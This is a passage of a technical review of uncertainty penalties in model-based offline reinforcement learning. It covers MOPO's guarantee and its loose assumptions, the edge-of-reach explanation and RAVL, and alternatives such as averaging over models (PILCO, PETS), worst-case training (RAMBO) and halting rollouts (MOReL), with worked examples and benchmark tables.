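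$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) \;=\; \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return. The factor of two arises because the return of $\pi$ under the model may be up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below its real return, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again.

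The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. One such policy is that of the people or controllers who produced the recordings, because the model learned from their data and should be accurate along their paths. The guarantee also applies to the best possible policy, but it is strong only if the model is reliable along that policy's path. If the best response to a queue of traffic is a manoeuvre that no driver in the data tried, and $u$ is large there, the theorem does not guarantee that the learned policy will find it.

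### How loose the bound can be

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the first version sets $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$. A distance of only 0.01 between the model and reality then gives a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels the largest possible reward for a step.

These penalties also add up. If $u$ is 0.01 at every step, $\epsilon_u$ is 1 and the learned policy may fall short of its competitor by 198. Returns in this example lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. To keep the shortfall to at most 10, $u$ would have to average about 0.0005 along the competitor's path. The model's probability for any event could then be off by no more than about 1 in 4,000, under the usual definition of total variation.

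The first version fails for the simulated robots in D4RL. Their physics is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point, while MOPO's networks predict a normal distribution. A continuous distribution gives any single point a probability of zero, so $D$ equals its maximum of 2 however accurate the prediction is. A valid penalty of this kind would be 198 at every step, whatever the action, so it could not help the policy choose between actions.

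The second version avoids this problem, but Yu and colleagues concede that its smoothness assumption is generally impossible to verify. The assumption is doubtful in driving, where a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision, so $L$ may have to be very large.

### The other premises in practice

The theorem also requires $u$ to bound the model's error everywhere, but MOPO's estimate is not guaranteed to do so. Lu and colleagues call this a breakdown between theory and practice, and it also affects MOReL.

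Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the premise holds. Their test concerns the *critic*, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns from a target, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

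If $s'$ comes from the model, the target may differ from its average in the real system. This difference is the *Bellman error*. A general theorem has the same form as MOPO's: if the penalty is at least as large as the size of the Bellman error everywhere, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path.

Akgül and colleagues ran trained policies in the real simulator for ten episodes and compared penalty and error at every tenth step. MOPO's penalty was large enough to cover the error at only 1 to 14 per cent of the points, depending on the task. The figure is low partly because the penalty measures spread in the state while the error is in units of reward, and a larger weight on the penalty would raise it. MOPO's policies performed reasonably well in these tasks even though the penalty was nearly always smaller than the theorem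 requires, so the guarantee can't explain their performance. They probably did well because the penalty roughly ranks actions by how unreliable the model's predictions about them are.

The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest penalised return, which no method of training neural networks can ensure. Violating this assumption matters less, because the lower bound holds for every policy. Even with a poor optimiser, the penalised return won't overestimate the real return. If the optimiser falls short of the best penalised return by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

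Finally, the theorem applies to infinite rollouts that start from the task's initial states. On D4RL, MOPO's rollouts start from recorded states and last for one or five steps, and the critic estimates the rest of the return. The proof doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

### MOPO with and without its penalty

Yu and colleagues built MOPO on MBPO, which trains a policy on short rollouts in a learned model and has no uncertainty penalty. On 12 D4RL tasks, MOPO averaged 36.7 out of about 100, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, and scored higher on 11 of the tasks.

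The exception was Hopper with a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. A network that imitated the recordings scored 111.9. According to the theorem, the penalised policy should do about as well as the policy that produced the data, so this result is further evidence that the theorem's premises did not hold.

In a second experiment they removed the penalty from MOPO itself. They also tried using the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator, as the penalty. The table gives average total reward. For the first two tasks, the recordings include everything a policy did while it was still learning. The other two are the harder tasks with changed goals. In one the goal is to jump, and in the other a four-legged robot, the Ant, has to run at an angle of 30 degrees.

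| Task | MOPO | Without the penalty | True error as the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,984 ± 148 |
| Walker2d, walking | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 | – |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 | 3,819 ± 136 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 | – |

Removing the penalty left the average for HalfCheetah running unchanged and only made the results less consistent, so the first row doesn't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty is imperative. In the walking task, the difference with and without the penalty is smaller than the spread between MOPO's runs.

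The penalty mattered far more when the policy had to leave the data. The best recorded attempts would have earned 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for running at an angle, and MOPO beat both. Without the penalty, the Ant running at an angle earned almost nothing, although the recordings averaged 867. The result for jumping is less clear, because the runs without a penalty averaged −981 but varied enormously. MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971. This is well below MOPO, but it suggests that the −981 depends on details other than the penalty. In both tasks, Yu and colleagues also departed from their algorithm by using random actions in the rollouts, which worked better than the policy's own.

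The policy could depart only so far from the recordings. When the Ant had to run at 45 degrees, MOPO earned 2,571, while the best recorded attempt earned 3,169. At 60 degrees it earned 841, about the recorded average, and at 90 degrees it earned −503. Its advantage over methods that learn without a model also varied between tasks. The best of those methods earned 1,070 for jumping but 2,333 for the 30-degree run, not far behind MOPO.

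Using the true error as the penalty helped a little in one task and not at all in the other, so better estimates of the model's error might not have improved MOPO much in these tasks. The true error is also not quite the penalty the theory calls for, because the harm depends on how much an error changes the value of the next state. In the lorry example, the same 6-metre error hid a cost of 23 at one step and 2 at another.

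### Choosing λ without real tests

Since $u$ is not a true bound on the error, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$. It should be larger than the theory prescribes if $u$ underestimates the error and smaller if $u$ overestimates it. On D4RL they chose whichever of the values 1 and 5 gave the better final score, except on two tasks, where they used 0.5 and 2.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) explains, for a similar planner, that a penalty weight of zero gives ordinary planning with a learned model, whose errors the planner can exploit. With an infinite weight, the reward no longer matters and the planner only tries to stay close to the data. This amounts to imitation if an expert produced the data, but if the data came from random actions, the planner merely stays near whatever those actions reached.

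The right penalty weight depends on the data as well as the task. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) added a disagreement penalty to a latent world model that learns from images. A weight of 10 worked in most settings, but the datasets of random behaviour needed 3 and one other needed 8.

Finding these values requires trying policies in the real system, which the offline setting rules out. Benechehab and colleagues note that researchers still allow their offline algorithms a number of real tests. Akgül and colleagues object that such tuning isn't feasible in realistic applications. A motorway controller that needs a separate road test for each candidate $\lambda$ loses much of the benefit of learning from recordings.

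Predicted returns can't replace those tests. The best penalised return can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, so choosing the weight with the highest penalised return always selects $\lambda = 0$. Comparing the policies by their unpenalised predictions also selects $\lambda = 0$, because the policy trained without a penalty maximises them.

Akgül and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison with one fixed weight for all methods and tasks. The datasets mixed random behaviour with recordings from a mediocre or expert policy, which made up 1 to 50 per cent of the data, and nobody had tuned the methods for them. MOPO averaged 34.8, while two later methods that penalise uncertainty about value, MOBILE and Akgül and colleagues' own MOMBO, averaged 45.4 and 45.1.

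### Penalising uncertainty about value

*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced MOBILE, which computes a critic target from each model's predicted next state and penalises disagreement between the targets. This penalty is closer to $G$, which is also a difference in value.

Suppose the models predict gaps of 60, 80 and 100 metres to the lorry ahead. The predictions differ widely, but none of these gaps is dangerous, so the targets are similar and MOBILE's penalty is small. If the models predict 2, 6 and 10 metres, the gaps differ much less but lead to much more varied outcomes, so the targets vary more and the penalty is larger. A penalty on the spread of states would instead be larger in the first case.

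In Akgül and colleagues' comparison on the 12 D4RL tasks, MOBILE averaged 79.8 and MOPO 67.6. Both used newer recordings and code, so MOPO's score isn't comparable with the earlier 36.7. More than half of the gain came from two Hopper tasks in which MOPO's score varied by about 40 points between runs. MOBILE's penalty also covered the Bellman error more often than MOPO's on all but one task, though how often it did so ranged from 3 to 85 per cent across tasks. MOBILE's penalty depends on a critic that also learns from the model and can be wrong. If the critic wrongly gives a 2-metre gap the same value as a 10-metre gap, the targets agree and the penalty disappears.

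MOMBO passes the mean and variance of the next state through the critic's layers, using exact formulas for each unit, instead of sampling next states. Akgül and colleagues derived a performance guarantee for the sampling approach but called it prohibitively loose because it grows with $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 1,170 for HalfCheetah. Their guarantee for MOMBO avoids this factor. MOMBO learned faster than MOBILE and covered the error more often on most tasks, but its average final score of 79.5 was almost the same as MOBILE's.

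Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the premise that $u$ must be valid everywhere. They train a model that gives each transition an *energy*, which is low if the transition resembles the data, and they stop the rollout where even the lowest-energy next state has a high energy. Elsewhere, they average the value estimates over ten samples from each of five models, so that randomness within a model largely cancels out, and penalise the spread of the five averages.

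Their guarantee requires the penalty to cover the error only in the low-energy region. For the high-energy region, it uses the worst case, adding a term of $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the best policy ever enters that region. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, a probability of one in twenty adds 10 to the possible shortfall. The bound is therefore useful only if the best policy seldom leaves the region covered by the data.

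Fang and colleagues also tested their method without the penalty while keeping the rule that stops rollouts. On three D4RL tasks with recordings from a half-trained policy, scores fell from 107.0 to 69.3, from 92.7 to 66.0 and from 76.9 to 54.9. The penalty is thus still necessary after the rule stops the most suspicious rollouts. But the full method averaged 80.8 on the 12 tasks, against a published 80.0 for MOBILE, so the weaker premise barely improved the scores. Fang and colleagues still tuned $\lambda$ for each task, between 0.5 and 2.5, along with the energy threshold.

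Some later methods do not rely on a separate estimate of the model's error. *COMBO* (2021) directly lowers the critic's estimates for states and actions that the model generates outside the data, and includes its own proof that these estimates are lower bounds. *VIPO* (2026) uses inconsistencies between value estimates to train the model.

For each action, Lin and colleagues obtain a lower bound from the five models, out of ten, that predict the lowest value, and they give the lowest predictions the most weight. A parameter they also call $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour the lowest predictions. They used one value of it for all tasks, and replacing it with a value about 40 per cent smaller or three times as large changed no score by more than 5.5 per cent. On the same 12 kinds of task, their scores average 81.7. This is some evidence that a method can match the tuned penalties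 without a separate weight for each task.

The paper's bound holds only if the true dynamics are among the sampled models, which is a strong assumption for networks that all learned from the same recordings. In the HalfCheetah task for which the paper plots both estimated and real returns, the estimate stayed just below the real return throughout training.

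## Whether model error is what the penalty corrects

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE penalise uncertainty on the grounds that a learned model makes errors and a policy will exploit them. If model error were the only problem, a policy trained in a perfect model would need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that training in a perfect model without a penalty failed on most tasks.

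### A perfect model without a penalty

The robots in D4RL exist only in a physics simulator, so the simulator can serve as a perfect model. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned networks with the simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged, so each rollout still started from a recorded state and lasted only a few steps.

In a deterministic simulator, the next state has no spread and there is no ensemble disagreement, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero. Sims and colleagues therefore use one set of runs to represent all three methods. The table compares those runs with MOBILE's scores with a learned model and its penalty. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" ones from everything a policy did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" ones from a half-trained policy and an expert.

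| Robot | Recordings | Learned model, MOBILE's penalty | Perfect model, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | medium | 74.6 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 ± 17.6 |
| Hopper | medium | 106.6 | 17.2 ± 11.1 |
| Hopper | mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 ± 32.2 |
| Hopper | medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 ± 6.8 |
| Walker2d | medium | 87.7 | 7.2 ± 1.6 |
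| Walker2d | mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| Walker2d | medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 ± 2.1 |

On five of the nine tasks the score fell below 20, and the average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. HalfCheetah with medium data hardly changed. (Its result is identical to the one below it, spread included, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with those of the true dynamics in different proportions for Walker2d with medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

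The main experiment shows that this training procedure can fail without a penalty even when the model is perfect, so the penalty must do something besides offset model error. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the penalty's benefit comes from each effect when the model is learned.

Ordinary online training in the same simulator works. The remaining difference is that rollouts in practice are far shorter than the full-length ones in MOPO's theorem.

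### A value that training never corrects

A rollout of a few steps can train a policy for a thousand-step task only because the critic estimates the rest of the return. The critic's training target is the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*, and it works as long as training also corrects the estimates used as targets.

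Suppose a car is closing on a lorry, and A, B, C and D are four successively smaller gaps. Holding speed takes the car from each gap to the next and earns a reward of 1 for progress. At D a collision is unavoidable, so its true value is −100. Braking at A, B or C is worth 5. The model predicts every gap correctly, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. The recordings contain only A and B, because every driver braked before reaching C.

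With rollouts of two steps, a car that holds its speed produces the sequences A, B, C and B, C, D. Each step gives the critic one transition, which it uses to update the value of the state where the transition starts. C ends the first sequence, but the second continues from C to D, so the critic updates C's value. D only appears at the end of a transition, so the critic uses D's value as a target but never updates it from anything that happens after D.

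If the network's arbitrary initial estimate for D is 50, the error spreads backwards:

| State | Estimated value if the car holds its speed | True value |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50 (never updated) | −100 |
| C | 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 | −89 |
| B | 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4 | −79.1 |
| A | 1 + 0.9 × 42.4 ≈ 39.2 | −70.2 |

The policy compares 46 with 5 at C and holds its speed. More two-step rollouts can't correct this, because none of them takes an action from D. A three-step rollout from B would reach the collision and correct the estimate.

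Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. They prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in the value of such a state adds an error of $\gamma^{j}\epsilon$ to the value of a state $j$ steps before it. In the example, the error of 150 at D becomes 135 at C and 121.5 at B.

This error can grow, whereas a fixed error would do limited damage. A single network estimates all the values, so raising its estimate for C tends to raise its estimate for D too. Suppose the estimate for D always stays 2 per cent above the estimate for C, and the discount is 0.99. Each round of updates then multiplies both estimates by at least $0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 1.01$. After 2,000 rounds they are about 300 million times as large.

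The selection effect described earlier makes this worse. Some untrained values are too low and others are too high. The policy moves towards the ones that are too high, so more of its rollouts end in edge-of-reach states.

Methods that learn from recordings without a model have a similar problem with actions. They compute their targets using the value of the action the new policy would take in the next state, and the recordings may not include that action. With a model, the policy can try the action in a rollout, which solves the problem except in states where the rollout has ended.

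### Tests of the explanation

When a learned model was used without a penalty, the critic's estimates for Walker2d with medium-expert data grew beyond $10^{10}$. At a discount of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its per-step value, so model error could explain these estimates only if the model predicted rewards of about $10^8$ per step. Sims and colleagues found that the average predicted reward was 3.96, the same as the true average. On two other tasks, the model's rewards were slightly too low (4.89 instead of 5.01, and 2.37 instead of 2.44).

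Exaggerated rewards therefore didn't cause the explosion. The comparison doesn't rule out other effects of model error, since a model could also predict a wrong next state that the critic overvalues.

A second test used a point moving on a plane. Each action shifted the point, and the reward depended on its position. The model was exact. Rollouts began in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while the full task lasted 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training and then began to move toward places it had not yet visited. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

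Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. The policy learned the task, even though the correction affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training. Because nothing else changed, this result is the best evidence that these states caused the failure. However, the experiment used a toy problem, and nobody could apply the correction in practice because it requires knowing the true values.

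Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained policies with no penalty and stopped each rollout when the disagreement among 100 learned models passed a threshold. The average score on the 12 D4RL tasks was 80.1 when they set the threshold at the highest disagreement on any recorded transition, but fell to 22.5 when they lowered it to the 90th percentile.

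A lower threshold discards the model's least reliable predictions, so it should have helped if model error were the main problem. But it also shortens rollouts, and with shorter rollouts the critic's estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned. The collapse may have been larger because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for long rollouts.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

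Sims and colleagues' remedy, *Reach-Aware Value Learning* or RAVL, leaves the model's predictions unpenalised on D4RL. It trains $N$ critics and builds every target from the lowest of their estimates:

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The critics start from different random weights. Training brings their estimates together in the states it updates but not in edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is likely to be well below the average. If three critics value D at 50, 10 and −30, the target for holding speed at C is $1 - 0.9 \times 30 = -26$. Braking, at 5, now looks better, even though the lowest estimate for D is still 70 too high.

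Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates is also an uncertainty penalty, though the uncertainty is about values. According to Smith and Winkler's figures for independent normal errors, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, compared with only 0.56 for the lower of two, the number the standard algorithm uses. Increasing the number of critics therefore has much the same effect as increasing $\lambda$. RAVL used ten critics on 11 of the 12 D4RL tasks and 30 on the other, with an extra training term that kept them from becoming too similar.

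With the perfect model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine tasks in the table, compared with 38.5 for the runs without a penalty. It scored 107.2 on Hopper with medium-expert data and 101.2 on Walker2d with medium data. Sims and colleagues retuned the extra term's weight for this test, while the other methods had no comparable setting to adjust, but tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

With a learned model, RAVL averaged 93.8 on the same nine tasks. A perfect model raised that average by only about two points, which suggests that model error lowers scores little on this benchmark once something else controls the value estimates. Across all 12 tasks with learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. A method that doesn't penalise the model's uncertainty can therefore score nearly as well as the best method that does.

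The advantage over learning with no model was small. EDAC, which applies the same rule directly to the recordings, averaged 76.0. Its critics' estimates differ for any action that the recordings lack, so its policy has to stay close to recorded behaviour. RAVL's critics learn from rollouts of the new policy, and their estimates differ mainly for states at the edge. RAVL's policy can therefore move further from recorded behaviour, which helped on HalfCheetah, where it scored 78.7 against EDAC's 65.9 with medium data and 74.9 against 61.3 with mixed data.

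If edge-of-reach states are the main problem on D4RL, the success of MOPO and its successors needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues argue that these methods solve the problem by accident, because model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both become more common further from the recordings. On three tasks, the correlations between MOPO's penalty and the variance among RAVL's critics were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. Even on the task with the highest correlation, the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variation.

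A rough overlap might be enough, since the penalty only has to make the edge unattractive. The overlap being only rough could also help explain why Yu and colleagues gained so little when they used the model's true error as the penalty. A more accurate measure of model error is not necessarily a better guide to which values the critic has never corrected.

### Methods outside the argument

Sims and colleagues go too far in concluding that all existing methods with such penalties fail in a perfect model. They count MOReL among these methods, but Ni and colleagues point out that it can use rollouts of up to 500 steps. With a discount of 0.99, 95 per cent of an error in the last state's value remains after passing back through 5 steps, but only 0.7 per cent after 500. So runs with rollouts of a few steps don't show that MOReL would fail.

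The claim that every penalty disappears also depends on the simulator being deterministic. A perfect model of motorway traffic would still predict a spread of outcomes, because other drivers are unpredictable. MOPO penalises that spread, so its penalty would stay above zero.

The argument doesn't apply to Henaff and colleagues' driving policy either, because their objective has no critic and so no bootstrapped target. Their unpenalised policy exploited black images that a perfect model would not have predicted. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller also learned without a critic, so the model caused its failure too.

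The same holds for planners that only add up predicted costs. With a short horizon, such a planner counts every cost beyond it as zero, but this error doesn't grow during training. A planner that adds a learned terminal cost can have both problems, because the model may mispredict the last state and the terminal cost may misjudge it.

Online experiments with MBPO, the algorithm on which MOPO builds, show both model error and other causes of failure. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with one-step rollouts on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. On six tasks, the policy never did better than random behaviour. Even on its own training data, the learned model had errors above 25 per cent of the size of the true values, and above 100 per cent for the hopping robot.

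They then gave MBPO a perfect model on six tasks, including some it had previously failed completely. The policy improved on those, so model error had been a cause of the failure. But on four of the six tasks, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than the same algorithm without model data. Edge-of-reach states may not be the reason, because an online controller can visit them and correct their values. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil attribute part of the remaining problem to networks that become harder to train over time.

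Sims and colleagues say that models for the main offline benchmarks are unusually accurate, which lets edge-of-reach effects dominate, and that elsewhere model error and edge-of-reach effects may occur together. Their work on images supports this. When they added several critics to a latent world model, they kept its disagreement penalty at a weight of 10 because removing it made the results worse. The combination of critics and penalty averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the original method, a difference well within the spread between runs.

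Ni and colleagues also found that a penalty can help even with their longer rollouts. Adding one raised their score on Hopper with medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but it made little difference on average across the 12 tasks.

Later work has only partly adopted the distinction. Park and Levine (2026), in *MAC-v2*, still describe the main danger as a policy exploiting the model's inaccuracies, and list Sims and colleagues' method among the uncertainty penalties that address it. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two errors. Short rollouts make the critic rely more on its own biased estimates, while long ones accumulate the model's errors. Shortening rollouts to limit model error may therefore increase the need for protection against overestimated values. A penalty based on model uncertainty provides less of that protection as the model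 improves.

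## Averaging, stopping and down-weighting as alternatives to a penalty

Instead of adding a model's estimated uncertainty to the cost, some methods average the task cost over several plausible models, some end a rollout once the uncertainty passes a threshold, and some give uncertain rewards less weight. Each leaves different errors for the optimiser to exploit, and averaging can even make uncertain plans more attractive.

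### Averaging over plausible models

Suppose a vehicle should stop at position 10. One plan will certainly take it to position 5. For another plan, one of two equally plausible models predicts that the vehicle will stop at 0 and the other predicts 10. The planner compares the plans by their average cost over the two models.

| Cost of a miss | Plan that surely reaches 5 | Plan that reaches 0 or 10 |
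|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the target | 25 | 50 |
| Distance to the target | 5 | 5 |
| 0 at the target, 1 anywhere else | 1 | 0.5 |

With the squared distance, the planner avoids the uncertain plan. With the plain distance it has no preference, and with the all-or-nothing cost it chooses the uncertain plan. For a target $g$ and a predicted position $x$ with average $\bar x$, the squared cost averages to

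$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-g)^2\big] = (\bar x - g)^2 + \operatorname{var}(x).$$

Both plans have an average position of 5, so the difference of 25 is all variance. Averaging a squared cost is therefore the same as adding a penalty on variance with a fixed weight of 1. This variance includes any randomness in the system as well as disagreement between models. For other smooth costs, a similar formula holds approximately when the spread is small:

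$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)] \approx c(\bar x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, c''(\bar x)\operatorname{var}(x).$$

Uncertainty raises the average cost where the cost curves upwards and lowers it where the cost curves downwards. In the lorry example, the cost rises in a straight line as the gap falls below 20 metres. If two models predict gaps of 5 and 15 metres, the average cost is 10, the same as for a gap known to be 10 metres, so averaging would not discourage the uncertain plan.

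PILCO, a method from 2011, minimises an average of this kind. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it more fully. Its model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is narrow near the recorded data and wide elsewhere. Far from the data, the model's average prediction is that the state will not change, and the variance is large. To predict several steps ahead, PILCO passes a normal distribution over states through the model, approximates the result by another normal distribution, and repeats. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, using exact gradients of this approximation.

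Deisenroth and colleagues use a cost that is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. In one dimension, with $d$ the distance from the average predicted position to the target, $s$ the standard deviation of the prediction and $w$ the width of the low-cost region, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = 1 - \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(w^2+s^2)}\right).$$

When $w = 1$, a prediction centred at a distance of 5 from the target has an expected cost of almost exactly 1 if it has no uncertainty, and 0.88 if its standard deviation is 5. For a prediction centred on the target, the corresponding costs are 0 and 0.80. The policy therefore favours uncertain states when it is far from the target and predictable ones when it is close.

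Deisenroth and colleagues treat this as a natural balance between exploring and exploiting what the model has learned. It suits PILCO, which learns online. In the offline setting, the same cost would send the controller into unfamiliar states, and no new data would correct the model.

### What the optimiser can exploit in an average

If the true model is a random draw from the distribution over models, the cost averaged over that distribution is an unbiased prediction for every plan, including the one the optimiser picks. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy again, and it needs no penalty. But in practice a designer usually has a handful of networks that may make the same errors, so their average may still be biased.

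Averaging five models can change which kind of plan the planner picks in the earlier example, which had 100 familiar plans and 100 unfamiliar ones. The familiar plans truly cost 10, and their prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar plans truly cost 15, and their errors had a standard deviation of 5. If the models make independent errors, averaging divides both standard deviations by $\sqrt 5$. The lowest average prediction is then about 8.9 for familiar plans and 9.4 for unfamiliar ones, so the planner usually picks a familiar plan. With 1,000 plans of each kind, the lowest predictions are about 8.6 and 7.8, so the planner usually picks an unfamiliar plan again. It also does so with only 100 of each kind if the models share half of their error variance, because the lowest predictions are then about 8.1 and 5.3.

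Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a planner called PETS that averages over five networks. Each network predicts a distribution over next states and learns from its own resampled copy of the data. To score a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to a network. It then samples successive states for each particle and averages the total reward across particles. The planner refines the sequences with the best averages and replans after every action.

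A particle can keep the same network for the whole rollout or switch to a randomly chosen one after every step. Suppose the networks disagree about a constant sideways drift, with half predicting 1 centimetre per step to the left and half 1 centimetre to the right. After nine steps, particles that keep their network are 9 centimetres off to the left or right. If they switch at every step, the drifts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sideways position is 3 centimetres. Keeping the network represents lack of knowledge better, because the real system has one drift that doesn't change.

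On four simulated tasks, PETS took fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of a standard model-free method. On HalfCheetah, it needed 1/125 as much data. When Chua and colleagues varied the model, ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network that predicts one outcome did worst overall.

These results show the value of modelling uncertainty, but they don't show that the planner did well because it avoided uncertain plans. The choice of model affected performance much more than how the planner propagated uncertainty through the rollout, which made only minor differences. The better models may have overfitted less when data were scarce. PETS also collected new data after every trial, so it could correct predictions that were too optimistic.

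A designer can also judge each plan by the worst plausible model instead of the average. In the stopping example, the uncertain plan then has a squared cost of 100 and the certain plan 25. With the all-or-nothing cost, both plans score 1. Under this rule, disagreement between models therefore never makes a plan look better. RAMBO, an offline method that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, searches for the worst plausible model during training. It alternates between improving the policy and retraining the model to lower the policy's predicted value, while still requiring the model to fit the recordings.

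The optimiser can still exploit any optimistic error that this retraining fails to remove. Worst-case planning can also discard good plans. If one model in a hundred predicts a crash in a safe gap, the average predicted cost changes only slightly, but a strict worst-case planner rejects the gap.

### Ending the rollout in a bad state

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use uncertainty to decide where the model stops applying. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the model's error there is at most $\alpha$. In practice, they train four networks and call a pair unknown when any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an extra state, HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a reward of $-\kappa$.

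*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this two-way classification with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty that varies with the uncertainty. The difference matters most for a path that briefly enters an unknown region.

Suppose a vehicle has 20 steps to reach its destination, and each step before arrival costs 1. One shortcut takes 10 steps, with an uncertainty of 3 at the fifth and sixth steps and 0 at the others. A second shortcut also takes 10 steps, with an uncertainty of 1.9 at every step. A familiar detour takes all 20 steps with no uncertainty. The table compares a penalty of weight 1 with two rules that end the rollout when the uncertainty exceeds 2.

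| Route | Task cost | With the penalty | Stop, then pay 10 per step | Stop, then pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut, uncertain for two steps | 10 | 16 | 155 | 5 |
| Short cut, slightly uncertain throughout | 10 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Familiar detour | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The planner with the penalty takes the brief crossing because two uncertain steps add less to the total cost than the detour would. With the costly stop, the planner avoids that crossing and takes the other short cut, where the uncertainty stays just below the threshold. The stop adds no cost below the threshold, so the optimiser can exploit every error there. A penalty would add to the cost at each of those steps, by 19 in total.

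Whether the brief crossing is a mistake depends on what happens after it. If the error is one of the short spikes that Lu and colleagues observed, stopping discards the good predictions that follow. But an error can also move the rollout somewhere the car could never reach. If the model wrongly predicts that the car will pass through a barrier, the training data may cover the road beyond it well, so a penalty applies only at the barrier. The optimiser can still choose that route if the false benefits beyond the barrier outweigh the penalty. MOReL prevents this because it counts no reward after an unknown step.

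Kidambi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for MOReL. Assume that the optimiser finds the best policy in the modified model and that the distribution of starting states is known. With rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$ and $\kappa = r_{\max}$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

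where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real system. The second term falls as $T$ grows. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 73 if the best policy reaches unknown ground after 100 steps and 1.3 if it does so after 500.

The first term requires the same model accuracy as MOPO's guarantee. MOReL needs this accuracy only for known state-action pairs, but the disagreement between its four networks cannot guarantee it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the practical version of MOReL, just as MOPO's proof doesn't cover the practical version of MOPO.

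Kidambi and colleagues also ran the same learner without the safeguard. It did about as well as some earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With the safeguard, learning was much steadier, and the predicted return never rose far above the real return.

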